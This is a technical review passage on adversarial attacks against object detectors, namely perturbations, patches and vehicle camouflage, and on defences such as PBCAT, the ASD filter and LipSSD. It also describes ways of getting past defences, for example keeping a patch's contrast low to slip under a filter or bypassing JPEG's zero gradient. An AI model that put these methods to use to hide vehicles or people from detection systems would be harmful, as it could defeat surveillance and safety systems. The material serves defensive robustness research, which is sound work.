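Fang and colleagues ran TOG for 80 rounds per image with a budget of 100/255, but didn't name the norm. TOG normally limits the L∞ size. If they did the same, each pixel value could change by up to 100 levels, 12.5 times the usual 8, so the experiment didn't test imperceptible changes. If they limited the L2 size instead, the changes averaged about half a level per value on a typical car in LINZ, much less than the usual budget allows.

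The changes were also confined to the vehicle. A LINZ image covers 14 by 14 metres, so a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide takes up about 4% of it. Under the linear approximation, and with equal gradients everywhere, changing 4% of the pixels by 100 levels has the same effect as changing all of them by 4. That is half the usual budget. (The approximation is poor for changes as large as 100 levels, and gradients are probably larger on the car than elsewhere.)

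Attacks on the whole image have done far more damage with smaller changes. The original TOG cut Faster R-CNN's mAP almost to zero with changes of 8 levels, and the attack on attention cut DETR's mAP by more than 90% with changes of 2 levels. Restricting the area of an attack does not necessarily protect a detector either. Li, Bian and colleagues roughly halved a Faster R-CNN's AP50 with faint rectangles outside the objects. TOG's weak result in the vehicle study is therefore probably only partly due to confining its changes to the vehicle.

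AP50 may also hide some of TOG's effect, because it can stay the same when confidence scores fall. Fang and colleagues report no comparison of the attacks at a fixed confidence threshold.

The patches were at a different disadvantage, because Fang and colleagues trained one patch with each method and used it on all images, whereas every vehicle got its own camouflage. A shared patch has to work on cars, boats and aeroplanes, and it covers only part of each. Comparing it with a shared texture such as ACTIVE's would be fairer.

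The comparison therefore shows that an attacker who is allowed to repaint a whole vehicle, with a new design for each photograph, can do much more than these four attacks did on the same vehicle. It doesn't show that detectors resist tiny changes in general, and the results for whole images contradict that claim when the attacker has the detector's parameters.

### Transfer and denoising

The camouflage also worked on models that Fang and colleagues had not used to build it. Besides testing detectors, they asked multimodal language models, which can answer questions about images, whether a vehicle was present. The last row gives the percentage of correct answers, and the other rows give AP50 in per cent.

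| Model tested | LINZ, no camouflage | LINZ, built on Faster R-CNN | LINZ, built on ViTDet | COCO, no camouflage | COCO, built on Faster R-CNN | COCO, built on ViTDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | – | 11.4 | 85.6 | – | 38.5 |
| ViTDet | 97.8 | 33.7 | – | 91.4 | 40.0 | – |
| YOLOv5 | 97.4 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 88.3 | 30.2 | 34.4 |
| YOLOv8 | 95.4 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 90.7 | 39.0 | 39.6 |
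| Multimodal models | 96.3 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 87.5 | 31.8 | 33.0 |

The camouflage transfers strongly in both directions between a CNN and a transformer backbone. On LINZ, the camouflage built on ViTDet did more damage to Faster R-CNN (11.4) than the camouflage built on Faster R-CNN itself (22.9). Fang and colleagues did not test how well TOG or the patches transfer, so we can't conclude from the table that camouflage transfers better.

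The multimodal models' results suggest why the camouflage transfers. These models work very differently from Faster R-CNN, yet on LINZ they failed to recognise the vehicle in almost nine out of ten images. The edit may remove much of what makes a car look like a car. If so, a person might miss the car too, and the edit would be camouflage in the traditional sense rather than a cause of errors only machines make. Fang and colleagues did not ask people whether they could still find the vehicle.

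Fang and colleagues did test whether filtering the image restores the detections. On COCO, a standard denoising filter raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 15.0 to 29.8 with the image-level method and from 16.6 to 28.2 with the scene-level one. For ViTDet, the scores rose from 19.2 to 36.4 and from 12.5 to 27.4. The filter restored between 17% and 24% of the lost accuracy, and a smoothing filter restored less. They attribute the limited recovery to their attack changing the vehicle's appearance and not depending on fragile fine detail. This is plausible, but since denoising helped at all, some of the attack probably does lie in fine detail. They did not run TOG through the same filters, so the test doesn't measure how much better the camouflage withstands filtering than a perturbation does.

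### Whether people notice

Fang and colleagues describe their camouflage as stealthier than earlier attacks. In their main human study, participants saw a photograph, the reference area and three edited versions of the vehicle, and chose the version that best matched the reference. They chose the new camouflage over two older style-based attacks, AdvCAM and Diff-PGD, in 53.1% of cases for the image-level method and 85.3% for the scene-level method.

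This measures how well the style matches, not whether anyone would notice the vehicle, because participants could see the original photograph and knew the car had been edited. A car that closely matches a tree can still attract attention in a car park. In a second study, participants chose which vehicle looked most natural in the scene, but the only alternatives were weaker versions of the same method. Neither study included TOG or the patches.

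Dutta and Zhang tested directly whether people notice an attack. They showed participants pairs of images and let them answer that the left one, the right one, both or neither had been attacked. Participants rarely spotted the altered image. Such tests are rare for physical attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 papers that called their attack natural or stealthy. Eleven of these had no experiment to support the claim, and only five had tested it on people. More recently, Yan and colleagues (2026) wanted their clothing pattern to deceive human observers as well as detectors, but their evidence on its appearance is a score for how closely its colours match the surroundings.

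Li and colleagues also ran a study in which 126 people viewed simulated images of cars for 2.5 seconds each and rated how natural the cars looked from 1 to 5. Ordinary cars averaged 3.93, while MeshAdv, the most natural-looking of the five attacks, averaged 2.77. Viewing conditions strongly affected the ratings, and attacks looked more natural from further away. Eye tracking showed that people rated a car as less natural when they looked at it more.

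The same study gives reason for caution about tests that researchers run on their own attacks. *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021) presents a camouflage designed to escape human attention. In that paper's test, 106 people rated the naturalness of several car textures, and the 2021 camouflage scored 60.4%, compared with 43.4% for MeshAdv. Li and colleagues tested both and found MeshAdv more natural. They also found no sign that people looked at the 2021 camouflage differently from the other attacks.

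One older study compares all three kinds of attack by appearance, though for image classifiers. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), which introduced AdvCAM, 130 people saw images one at a time and judged whether each was "natural and realistic". They said yes to 19.0% of images with a patch, 77.3% of images with a PGD perturbation of 16 levels and 80.7% of images with camouflage. Camouflage can evidently look about as natural as a moderately strong perturbation. This test has no published figure for unaltered photographs, so it's unclear how close either comes to looking normal.

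### UYE: camouflage designed for people as well as detectors

*Unnoticed Yet Effective* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) made human judgement part of the optimisation. Its camouflage, UYE, starts as a texture that resembles photographs of the surroundings. The attacker then adjusts the texture to shift the attention of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, away from the vehicle and towards the background. Because this attention does not come from a detector, every result on a detector is a transfer result.

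To keep the texture natural, Xie and colleagues needed a way to score thousands of images during training. They asked 20 volunteers to rate seven kinds of camouflage, then gave the multimodal model GPT-4o the same task and revised its instructions until its average ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with the volunteers'. GPT-4o then rated 5,000 images, and a smaller network was trained to predict those ratings. The optimisation rewards textures that this network rates highly.

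In simulation, UYE cut Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 47.9 to 13.7 and YOLOv8's from 55.6 to 21.8. It also cut the scores of two transformer-based detectors, Co-DETR (from 59.6 to 27.7) and Grounding DINO (from 60.6 to 12.0). The starting texture, which only imitates the surroundings, was enough to cut Faster R-CNN to 24.7 and Grounding DINO to 34.1. Ordinary blending in therefore accounts for part of the drop, as in the work by Fang and colleagues.

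Volunteers gave UYE 6.0 out of 10 for naturalness, well above the 2.4 to 4.8 for four camouflages designed mainly to fool detectors. It was just below DAC, an older design that scored 6.1 but was less effective against detectors. The volunteers' results include no rating for an unpainted vehicle, but GPT-4o rated UYE as more natural than one, by 5.9 to 5.2. GPT-4o's ratings are poor evidence of what people would think, though, because the optimisation aims at its approval.

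The physical results are much weaker. Xie and colleagues printed the patterns on paper, stuck them on a toy truck and photographed it on asphalt. Grounding DINO's score for the truck fell from 0.922 to 0.802, but YOLOv8's rose from 0.739 to 0.838, so the camouflage made the truck easier for YOLOv8 to detect. Xie and colleagues still rank UYE first in this test, because half of the overall score depends on GPT-4o's rating of how the camouflage looks.

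### From projected images to a real car

Fang and colleagues tested their camouflage physically with a projector. For the aerial images, they fixed a 3D-printed car to a whiteboard and projected the photograph over both. For COCO, they printed 18 cm long models of whole scenes. They photographed each scene, computed a camouflage for that photograph, projected the result onto the model and took a second photograph.

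They did this with 15 images, nine from LINZ and six from COCO, and counted a vehicle as detected only if its score exceeded 0.948 on LINZ or 0.806 on COCO. These thresholds had given the best balance of precision and recall on other images. All 15 camouflaged vehicles scored below them, a success rate of 100%. Even if the images were a random sample, 15 successes out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 78%. The result also depends on the high thresholds. Scores were below 0.55 for the scene-level method on LINZ and below 0.71 for the image-level method on COCO, so some of these vehicles might count as detected at the common threshold of 0.5.

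A projector in a dark room is also a much easier medium than paint. Fang and colleagues worked in near darkness, where the projector supplied almost all the light and so controlled the colour of every point. Outdoors, sunlight, shadows and reflections change the colours that reach the camera, as they did with FCA's texture in the more realistic simulation. The phone stood close to the projector, so it photographed the pattern from the one direction they had computed it for. Camouflage painted on a vehicle has to work from all sides, including those the photograph doesn't show. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model the vehicle's shape or material and can't separate the colour of a surface from the light falling on it. The method therefore produces a picture of a camouflaged vehicle, not a design that someone could paint.

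They also tested whether one scene-level camouflage works in several places, but only digitally. They took two vehicles from each type of scene and pasted them into five new backgrounds, some with different weather or seasons. Faster R-CNN's AP50 fell from 99.5 with the original vehicles to 38.2 with the camouflaged ones. The pattern kept much of its effect, but the vehicle's angle and the light on it stayed the same.

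Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about real vehicles in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*. They optimised a texture on a 3D model to attack perception models that combine images from six cameras into a single map of the road seen from above, as many driving systems do. They printed the texture, stuck it on a full-size Audi and recorded it from 150 combinations of distance and angle, with other cars, scooters and pedestrians nearby.

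Depending on the model, the camouflage hid between 42% and 64% of the cars that the model had detected in normal paint. The strongest earlier texture in the study hid 29% to 43%. A box that overlapped the car by less than half counted as a miss, so the model may still have detected some of the "hidden" cars in roughly the right place.

The experiment also shows how much a texture depends on the type of system it targets. In simulation, ACTIVE's texture lowered the average precision of one of these models only from 0.721 to 0.664, while the new texture lowered it to 0.285. Neither team had used that model to build its texture. Lyu and colleagues did not adapt ACTIVE's texture to their setting, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Their own optimisation controls appearance only through a smoothness penalty, so nothing in it makes the car resemble its surroundings or an ordinary paint job.

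## Training and filtering against both kinds of attack: PBCAT and other defences

The operator of a detector rarely knows whether an attacker will alter image files, hold up a patch or wear patterned clothes, and a defence against one of these may do little against the others. Some defences retrain the detector, some filter the image, and a few offer a mathematical guarantee. Researchers have tested most defences against only one family of attacks, but two papers from Tsinghua University, from 2025 and 2026, test several families on the same detectors.

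### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training combines the attacker's optimisation problem with ordinary training:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, θ, y) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

E is the average over the training images. The inner maximisation, usually done with PGD, finds a damaging perturbation for the current detector. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. The two steps must alternate because each parameter update makes the previous perturbations less effective.

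Adversarial training with ten steps of PGD takes about eleven passes through the network for each parameter update, where ordinary training takes one. "Free" adversarial training reduces this computation by using one backward pass to get the gradients for both the parameters and the pixels. It updates the detector and the perturbation together and reuses each batch of images several times.

This kind of training is often called L∞ training when ε is small. To train against patches, the trainer multiplies δ by a mask M that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and replaces ε with a much larger limit β.

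### Does training on faint perturbations help against patches?

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, tested a Faster R-CNN trained against L∞ perturbations of up to 8 levels. They used photographs of people and built each attack against the detector under test.

The training worked very well against imperceptible attacks, the kind it was meant for. NumbOD cut the AP50 of an ordinary Faster R-CNN from 96.21 to 12.25, but a Faster R-CNN given this training still scored 93.31. Zhang and colleagues don't give the size of NumbOD's perturbations, so a stronger attack might do more damage. The training helped less against patches, raising AP50 from 36.99 to 55.46 against Thys and colleagues' handheld patch and only from 8.93 to 9.59 against a larger patch on a T-shirt.

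L∞ training therefore gives some protection against patches, but much less than against faint perturbations. The detector is trained on changes of up to 8 levels, and the changes in a patch are far larger.

### How PBCAT combines the two

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, tried to cover both cases by adding patches and a faint global perturbation to the same training images. For Faster R-CNN, the method works as follows:

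1. For each labelled object, decide at random, with a probability of 50%, whether to add a patch.
2. Place a square patch at a random point, usually near the centre of the object's box. Its side is 28% of the box's diagonal. If the position were fixed, the detector could learn to work out the box from the patch.
3. Divide the patch into 64 smaller squares and keep the 32 with the largest average gradient, where changes affect the loss most.
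4. Change the pixels in those squares by up to 64 levels, and every pixel in the image by up to 4.
5. Use one backward pass to update the detector, the patches and the global perturbation. Do this eight times with the same images before moving on.

On a person whose box is 100 by 200 pixels, the patch is 63 pixels wide and covers a fifth of the box. The squares left after step 3 cover a tenth of the box.

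Step 3 also saves time because PBCAT needs one pass however many objects an image contains. Earlier methods for classifiers tried several patch positions, which takes far more computation when there are many objects.

Li and colleagues trained versions of Faster R-CNN with parts of the method removed. The table gives AP50 for people under attack from the held patch and from two patterns that cover a person's clothes: AdvTexture, a repeating pattern with no restriction on its colours, and AdvCaT, which resembles ordinary camouflage cloth. The third row gives results for an earlier L∞ method that they used as their starting point.

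| Added to the training images | Held patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Faint global perturbation | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches and global perturbation | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected squares and global perturbation (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone did not protect the detector even against patches. Training on imperceptible perturbations, which are too faint to print, worked better against all three physical designs. Adding whole square patches to this training helped against the held patch but made the detector weaker against clothing. Only selecting squares by gradient improved all three results. When Li and colleagues instead kept half the squares at random, AP50 under AdvTexture was 14.2.

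PBCAT's success depends heavily on such settings. Selecting individual pixels instead of squares lowered AP50 under AdvTexture to 20.4, and keeping 70% of the squares lowered it to 19.0. Li and colleagues compared the settings on the same three attacks they used for their main results, so the chosen settings may work better against those attacks than against a new one.

### PBCAT on three detectors

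Li and colleagues also trained FCOS and DN-DETR, a detection transformer that DINO builds on, limiting the patch changes to 32 levels for both. The attacker again knew each trained detector's parameters and built the attack against it. The table gives AP50. The last column shows the average over all classes in COCO images with small patches on every object.

| Detector | Training | Held patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT | Small patches, COCO |
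|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 18.4 |
| | L∞ | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 | 30.7 |
| | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 | 37.8 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 17.6 |
| | L∞ | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 | 26.7 |
| | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 | 27.8 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| | L∞ | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 32.0 |
| | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 | 32.7 |

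(For Faster R-CNN under AdvTexture, Li and colleagues give 60.2 in their main results and 63.3 in the test of the method's parts, without explaining the difference.)

PBCAT has the highest score in every column for every detector, but the results of L∞ training vary by detector and attack. On FCOS, L∞ training raised AP50 under the two clothing patterns from about 0 to 30.1 and 17.7, but lowered it under the held patch from 53.9 to 29.9. On DN-DETR, it helped against the held patch but gave no protection against the clothing patterns. L∞ training therefore does not reliably protect detectors against physical attacks, and may even make them more vulnerable.

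Zhang and colleagues measured an AP50 of 93.87 on unaltered photographs for an L∞-trained FCOS, so a general loss of accuracy does not explain the harm to FCOS. One possible explanation is that the ordinary FCOS had gradients harder to follow, so the attacker's optimisation found a poor patch. If so, the ordinary detector's 53.9 overstates how well it resists patches, and PBCAT's 4-point lead over it understates the benefit of training.

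Li and colleagues also compared PBCAT with ten defences that don't use adversarial training, most of which try to find a patch and remove it or suppress its effect. Against clothing, none of the ten kept AP50 above 6.0 on Faster R-CNN, and L∞ training beat them all. Against the held patch, a filter called Jedi, which looks for regions with unusually high entropy, reached 64.4 compared with 56.1 for L∞ training. Li and colleagues' statement that L∞ training beat all ten is therefore true only for clothing.

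PBCAT did little harm to clean accuracy where Li and colleagues measured it. On photographs of people, Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 fell from 96.2 to 95.4, and on rendered images of people it rose from 86.4 to 92.5. But finding people in these pictures is easy, and there are no clean scores for FCOS, DN-DETR or the full set of 80 COCO classes. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for L∞ training. PBCAT also requires an adversarially pre-trained backbone, and Li and colleagues left out YOLO detectors because none was available for them.

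Li and colleagues did not test the finished PBCAT detector against imperceptible attacks, so it is unclear whether adding patches to the training weakens the protection that L∞ training normally gives. Their physical evidence is limited to four videos of people in patterned clothes. The trained detector found the person in most frames, but they give no exact figures.

### Training on the benchmark's attacks

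Winter and colleagues asked which imperceptible attacks make the best training material. They took the YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN from their benchmark, altered the VOC training photographs with one attack or a mixture, and continued training on the result. They then measured mAP under each attack. Here are the main results for YOLOv3, with OSFD and EBAD built on YOLOv3 itself:

| Further training on | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
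|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Unaltered photographs | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

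OSFD, which distorts the backbone's features, was the best single attack to train on. Training on it raised mAP under OSFD from 6.6 to 69.1 and lowered clean mAP by only 2.3 points. The trained detector's main weakness was EBAD at its strongest setting, which mostly changes labels. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images raised mAP under that attack from 53.5 to 64.8 and barely lowered the other scores.

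Even among whole-image perturbations, training against one attack did not always protect against another. A Faster R-CNN trained on CAA scored only 38.0 under OSFD, whereas one trained on OSFD scored 65.5 under CAA. Winter and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over poorly from weaker attacks to stronger ones. They did not test patches or camouflage.

They also recommend training on attacked images only. For YOLOv3, reducing the share of CAA images to a quarter of the training set raised clean mAP by 2 points but lowered mAP under OSFD by 30. The case for using only attacked images is weaker for Faster R-CNN trained on OSFD, where the same reduction raised clean mAP from 74.5 to 77.8 and lowered mAP under OSFD from 67.4 to 58.0. An operator who expects few attacks might prefer the mixed training set there.

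### Did the attacker get another turn?

In a white-box test of a defence, the attacker has to rebuild the attack against the defended detector. Otherwise, the test measures only whether an old attack still works after the detector has changed. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes this as a cat-and-mouse game in which an attacker builds a patch, the defender trains on it, the attacker builds a new patch against the trained detector, and so on.

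Winter and colleagues write that they tested the trained detectors against "the same set of attacks" and don't mention rebuilding any of the attacks against those detectors. They apparently didn't, because some detectors scored higher under attack than on clean images, which should not happen when an attack follows the detector's own gradients. The YOLOv3 trained on OSFD scored 73.5 on clean images and 73.9 under the weaker version of CAA, and the one trained on EBAD scored 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 under a weaker version of EBAD.

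Their training also differs from the min-max method because they altered the photographs once, in advance, and did not recompute the perturbations as the detector learned. The detector may have learned to ignore the particular patterns that OSFD produces for the original YOLOv3. The 69.1 is therefore best read as protection against an attacker who has the public version of the detector but not the retrained one, which is realistic because many operators start from public parameters. This caveat does not apply to the result for OSFD built on Faster R-CNN, where training raised YOLOv3's mAP from 22.4 to 69.8, because an attacker with only Faster R-CNN could not have recomputed the perturbations on the retrained YOLOv3.

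Rebuilding an attack against a defended detector can greatly lower that detector's score. Zhang and colleagues tested two clothing patterns designed to fool an ordinary Faster R-CNN, using 192 video frames of people wearing each pattern in real scenes. The ordinary detector scored 0.23 and 5.94, while the L∞-trained version scored 99.01 and 100. When Zhang and colleagues built new patterns against the trained version and rendered them on simulated people, it scored 29.08 and 39.59. The images differ between the two tests, but the ordinary detector failed in both, so most of the gap probably comes from rebuilding the patterns.

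### Filtering the image first

A filter changes the image before the detector processes it and usually requires no retraining. JPEG compression, the simplest example, stores fine detail coarsely, which can erase part of a faint perturbation, much as resizing does. Winter and colleagues note that JPEG compression can weaken perturbations but is not a complete defence by itself.

An attacker who knows about the filter can allow for it. JPEG rounds numbers, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD gets no useful direction. The usual solution is to compress the image normally when computing the loss, but treat compression as changing nothing when computing the gradient. Zhang and colleagues attacked a JPEG-based filter called FD-JPEG in this way. The L∞-trained Faster R-CNN had already learned to tolerate faint perturbations, so the filter only removed useful detail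 and lowered AP50 in every test, from 95.96 to 89.92 on clean images, from 93.31 to 84.44 under NumbOD and from 55.46 to 52.59 under the held patch.

Patches consist largely of big, strongly coloured shapes, which compression preserves. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a filter that looks for strong patterns at several scales, called Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD):

1. Convert the image to grey and divide it into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. In each block, measure the differences from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonals, and combine them into one strength.
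2. Add up the pixels of each block and halve the result. This gives an image half as wide and half as high, in which the same measurement finds coarser patterns. Do this for up to three levels.
3. Mark every area where the strength, averaged over its neighbours, exceeds a threshold.
4. Blur the marked areas in the original image.
5. Run the detector on the unfiltered image and on versions filtered with one, two and three levels, and merge the results with NMS.

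Step 5 is there because a pattern that is coarse on a nearby person is fine-grained on a distant one, and filtering too many levels can blur away a person who appears small in the image.

The filter can't detect faint perturbations because they are too weak to exceed its threshold on their own. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of at most ε has a strength of at most 2ⁱε at level i, where the threshold is 2ⁱ⁻¹ · 0.17. The perturbation alone can exceed the threshold only if ε is above 0.085, or about 22 brightness levels. A change of 8 levels reaches at most 37% of the threshold.

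The results for Faster R-CNN are consistent with this. The table gives AP50 in per cent, and each attack was designed to get past the defence in its row.

| Defence | Clean | NumbOD (imperceptible) | Held patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.21 | 12.25 | 36.99 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| ASD | 96.34 | 18.49 | 58.78 | 15.86 | 4.71 |
| L∞ training | 95.96 | 93.31 | 55.46 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
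| ASD and L∞ training | 96.12 | 93.23 | 88.00 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

This is the best available evidence on whether protection against patches also works against imperceptible perturbations, and for this filter it mostly does not. The two defences work well together because each stops attacks that the other misses. To get past the filter, an attacker can keep all the patch's pixel values within a band of about 43 levels. That made the patch more effective against ASD alone, but such a low-contrast patch hardly affected the trained detector, which kept an AP50 of 92.71. A patch strong enough to fool the trained detector tends to trigger the filter. The 88.00 in the table comes from the most damaging of three attacks that Zhang and colleagues designed against ASD.

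Results for PBCAT and for ASD combined with L∞ training are fairly comparable, because L∞ training alone scored almost the same in both papers. The combination scores higher under the held patch (88.0 versus 77.6) and AdvTexture (70.1 versus 60.2), while PBCAT scores slightly higher under AdvCaT (56.4 versus 54.6). On the T-shirt patch, where L∞ training alone was nearly useless, adding ASD raised AP50 from 9.59 to 62.04. The papers share several authors, so an independent test of either defence would be more convincing.

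The combination took 56.8 milliseconds to process an image on one graphics card, up from 22.5, because it runs the detector four times. It also lowered mAP on COCO from 37.4 to 34.9. Accuracy fell far more for YOLOv8, whose L∞-trained version scored only 66.25 on unaltered photographs of people, compared with about 94 to 96 for the trained FCOS and Faster R-CNN.

### LipSSD: limiting how much the network can react

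A detector can also be robust by design, without any attacked images in its training. A network g has a Lipschitz constant K if, for every image x and every change δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖δ‖₂

The output then never changes by more than K times the size of the change to the image. The constants of successive layers multiply, so 20 layers that can each double a difference could together enlarge it about a million times. If every layer has a constant of 1, the whole network does too.

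Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, rebuilt the one-stage detector SSD in this way. They recomputed the weights of each constrained layer so that it roughly preserves the size of what passes through it, because layers that shrank everything would be stable but learn poorly. They left NMS and the part that predicts box positions unconstrained. SLipSSD, a looser version, allows a larger constant to gain accuracy.

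They tested both against attacks with full access to the detector, on everyday photographs (VOC), driving images (KITTI) and simulated views of runways from aircraft (LARD). The table gives AP50 averaged over classes. ε is now an L2 budget, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Images and budget | Detector | Clean | PGD on class errors | TOG vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ε = 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
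| | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 19.5 |
| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 37.4 |
| KITTI, ε = 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 32.7 |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 76.3 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 75.9 |
| LARD, ε = 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 16.0 |
| | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 24.4 |
| | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 47.7 |

The constraint clearly helps. It lowers LipSSD's clean accuracy only slightly on KITTI and LARD, but by 22 points on VOC, which has 20 classes.

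The budgets are also very small. On VOC, with images of 300 by 300 pixels, an L2 size of 3 corresponds to changing every value by about 1.5 levels. On the other two datasets, with images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a size of 1 corresponds to about 0.14 levels per value. An attack can concentrate its changes, but these results are still weak evidence about the common budget of 8 levels everywhere. They are even weaker evidence about patches, which Lébé and colleagues did not test. Changing a square of 17 by 17 pixels from black to white has an L2 size of 29 in these units.

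Adversarial training and the Lipschitz constraint can complement each other. Lébé and colleagues trained SSD and SLipSSD on PGD attacks designed to cause class and box errors, then tested them with a perturbation budget of 5. SSD did slightly better against the training attacks, scoring 16.8 to SLipSSD's 13.2 for class errors. SLipSSD did better against attacks not used in training, scoring 20.3 to 15.1 under DAG and 53.7 to 38.4 under TOG's mislabelling attack. So the constraint seems to make the protection less specific to the training attacks. Lébé and colleagues did not try the constraint on detection transformers, because nobody has a good way to bound the Lipschitz constant of self-attention.

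### Defences with a guarantee

All the results so far come from tests against particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. A certified defence proves that no attack within a stated limit can change the result by more than a stated amount. LipSSD does not provide such a proof, partly because of its unconstrained box predictions and NMS.

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, presented the first certified defence for detection that works with any detector and needs no training. It covers changes of limited L2 size. The defender runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and takes the median of each output, such as the position of a box's left edge.

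The guarantee works because a small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's L2 budget is ε, the median output for the attacked image must lie between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the outputs for the original image, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When ε is half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the detector places the left edge before pixel 98 in 31% of the noisy copies and before pixel 104 in 69%, no attack within the budget can move the median outside the range from 98 to 104, apart from a small sampling error.

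An average would work much less well than the median. Its bounds become very loose when the outputs can vary widely, as a NeurIPS review of *Detection as Regression* (2020) explains. A few copies with the edge on the wrong side of the picture can shift the average a long way but hardly affect the median.

Chiang and colleagues' certified defence is slow. According to Lébé and colleagues, it ran the detector 2,000 times for each image, which would take 45 seconds at the 22.5 milliseconds per run that Zhang and colleagues measured for Faster R-CNN. Li and colleagues say that certified methods have so far worked only for very small perturbations. A patch is normally far outside the L2 limit, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

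*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends against patches by running an ordinary detector on copies of the image, each with a different part masked. It does not need to know the patch's shape, size or position. If one mask hides the whole patch and leaves enough of the object visible, the detector can find the object as if there were no attack. A separate procedure checks which objects the system is certain to detect, whatever the patch looks like and even if the attacker knows the defence.

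This guarantee applies only to objects that pass the check, and only against a single patch meant to hide them. It doesn't cover attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there. Masking also can't remove a perturbation that covers the whole image, or camouflage that covers the whole object, because a mask large enough to hide the attack would hide the object too.
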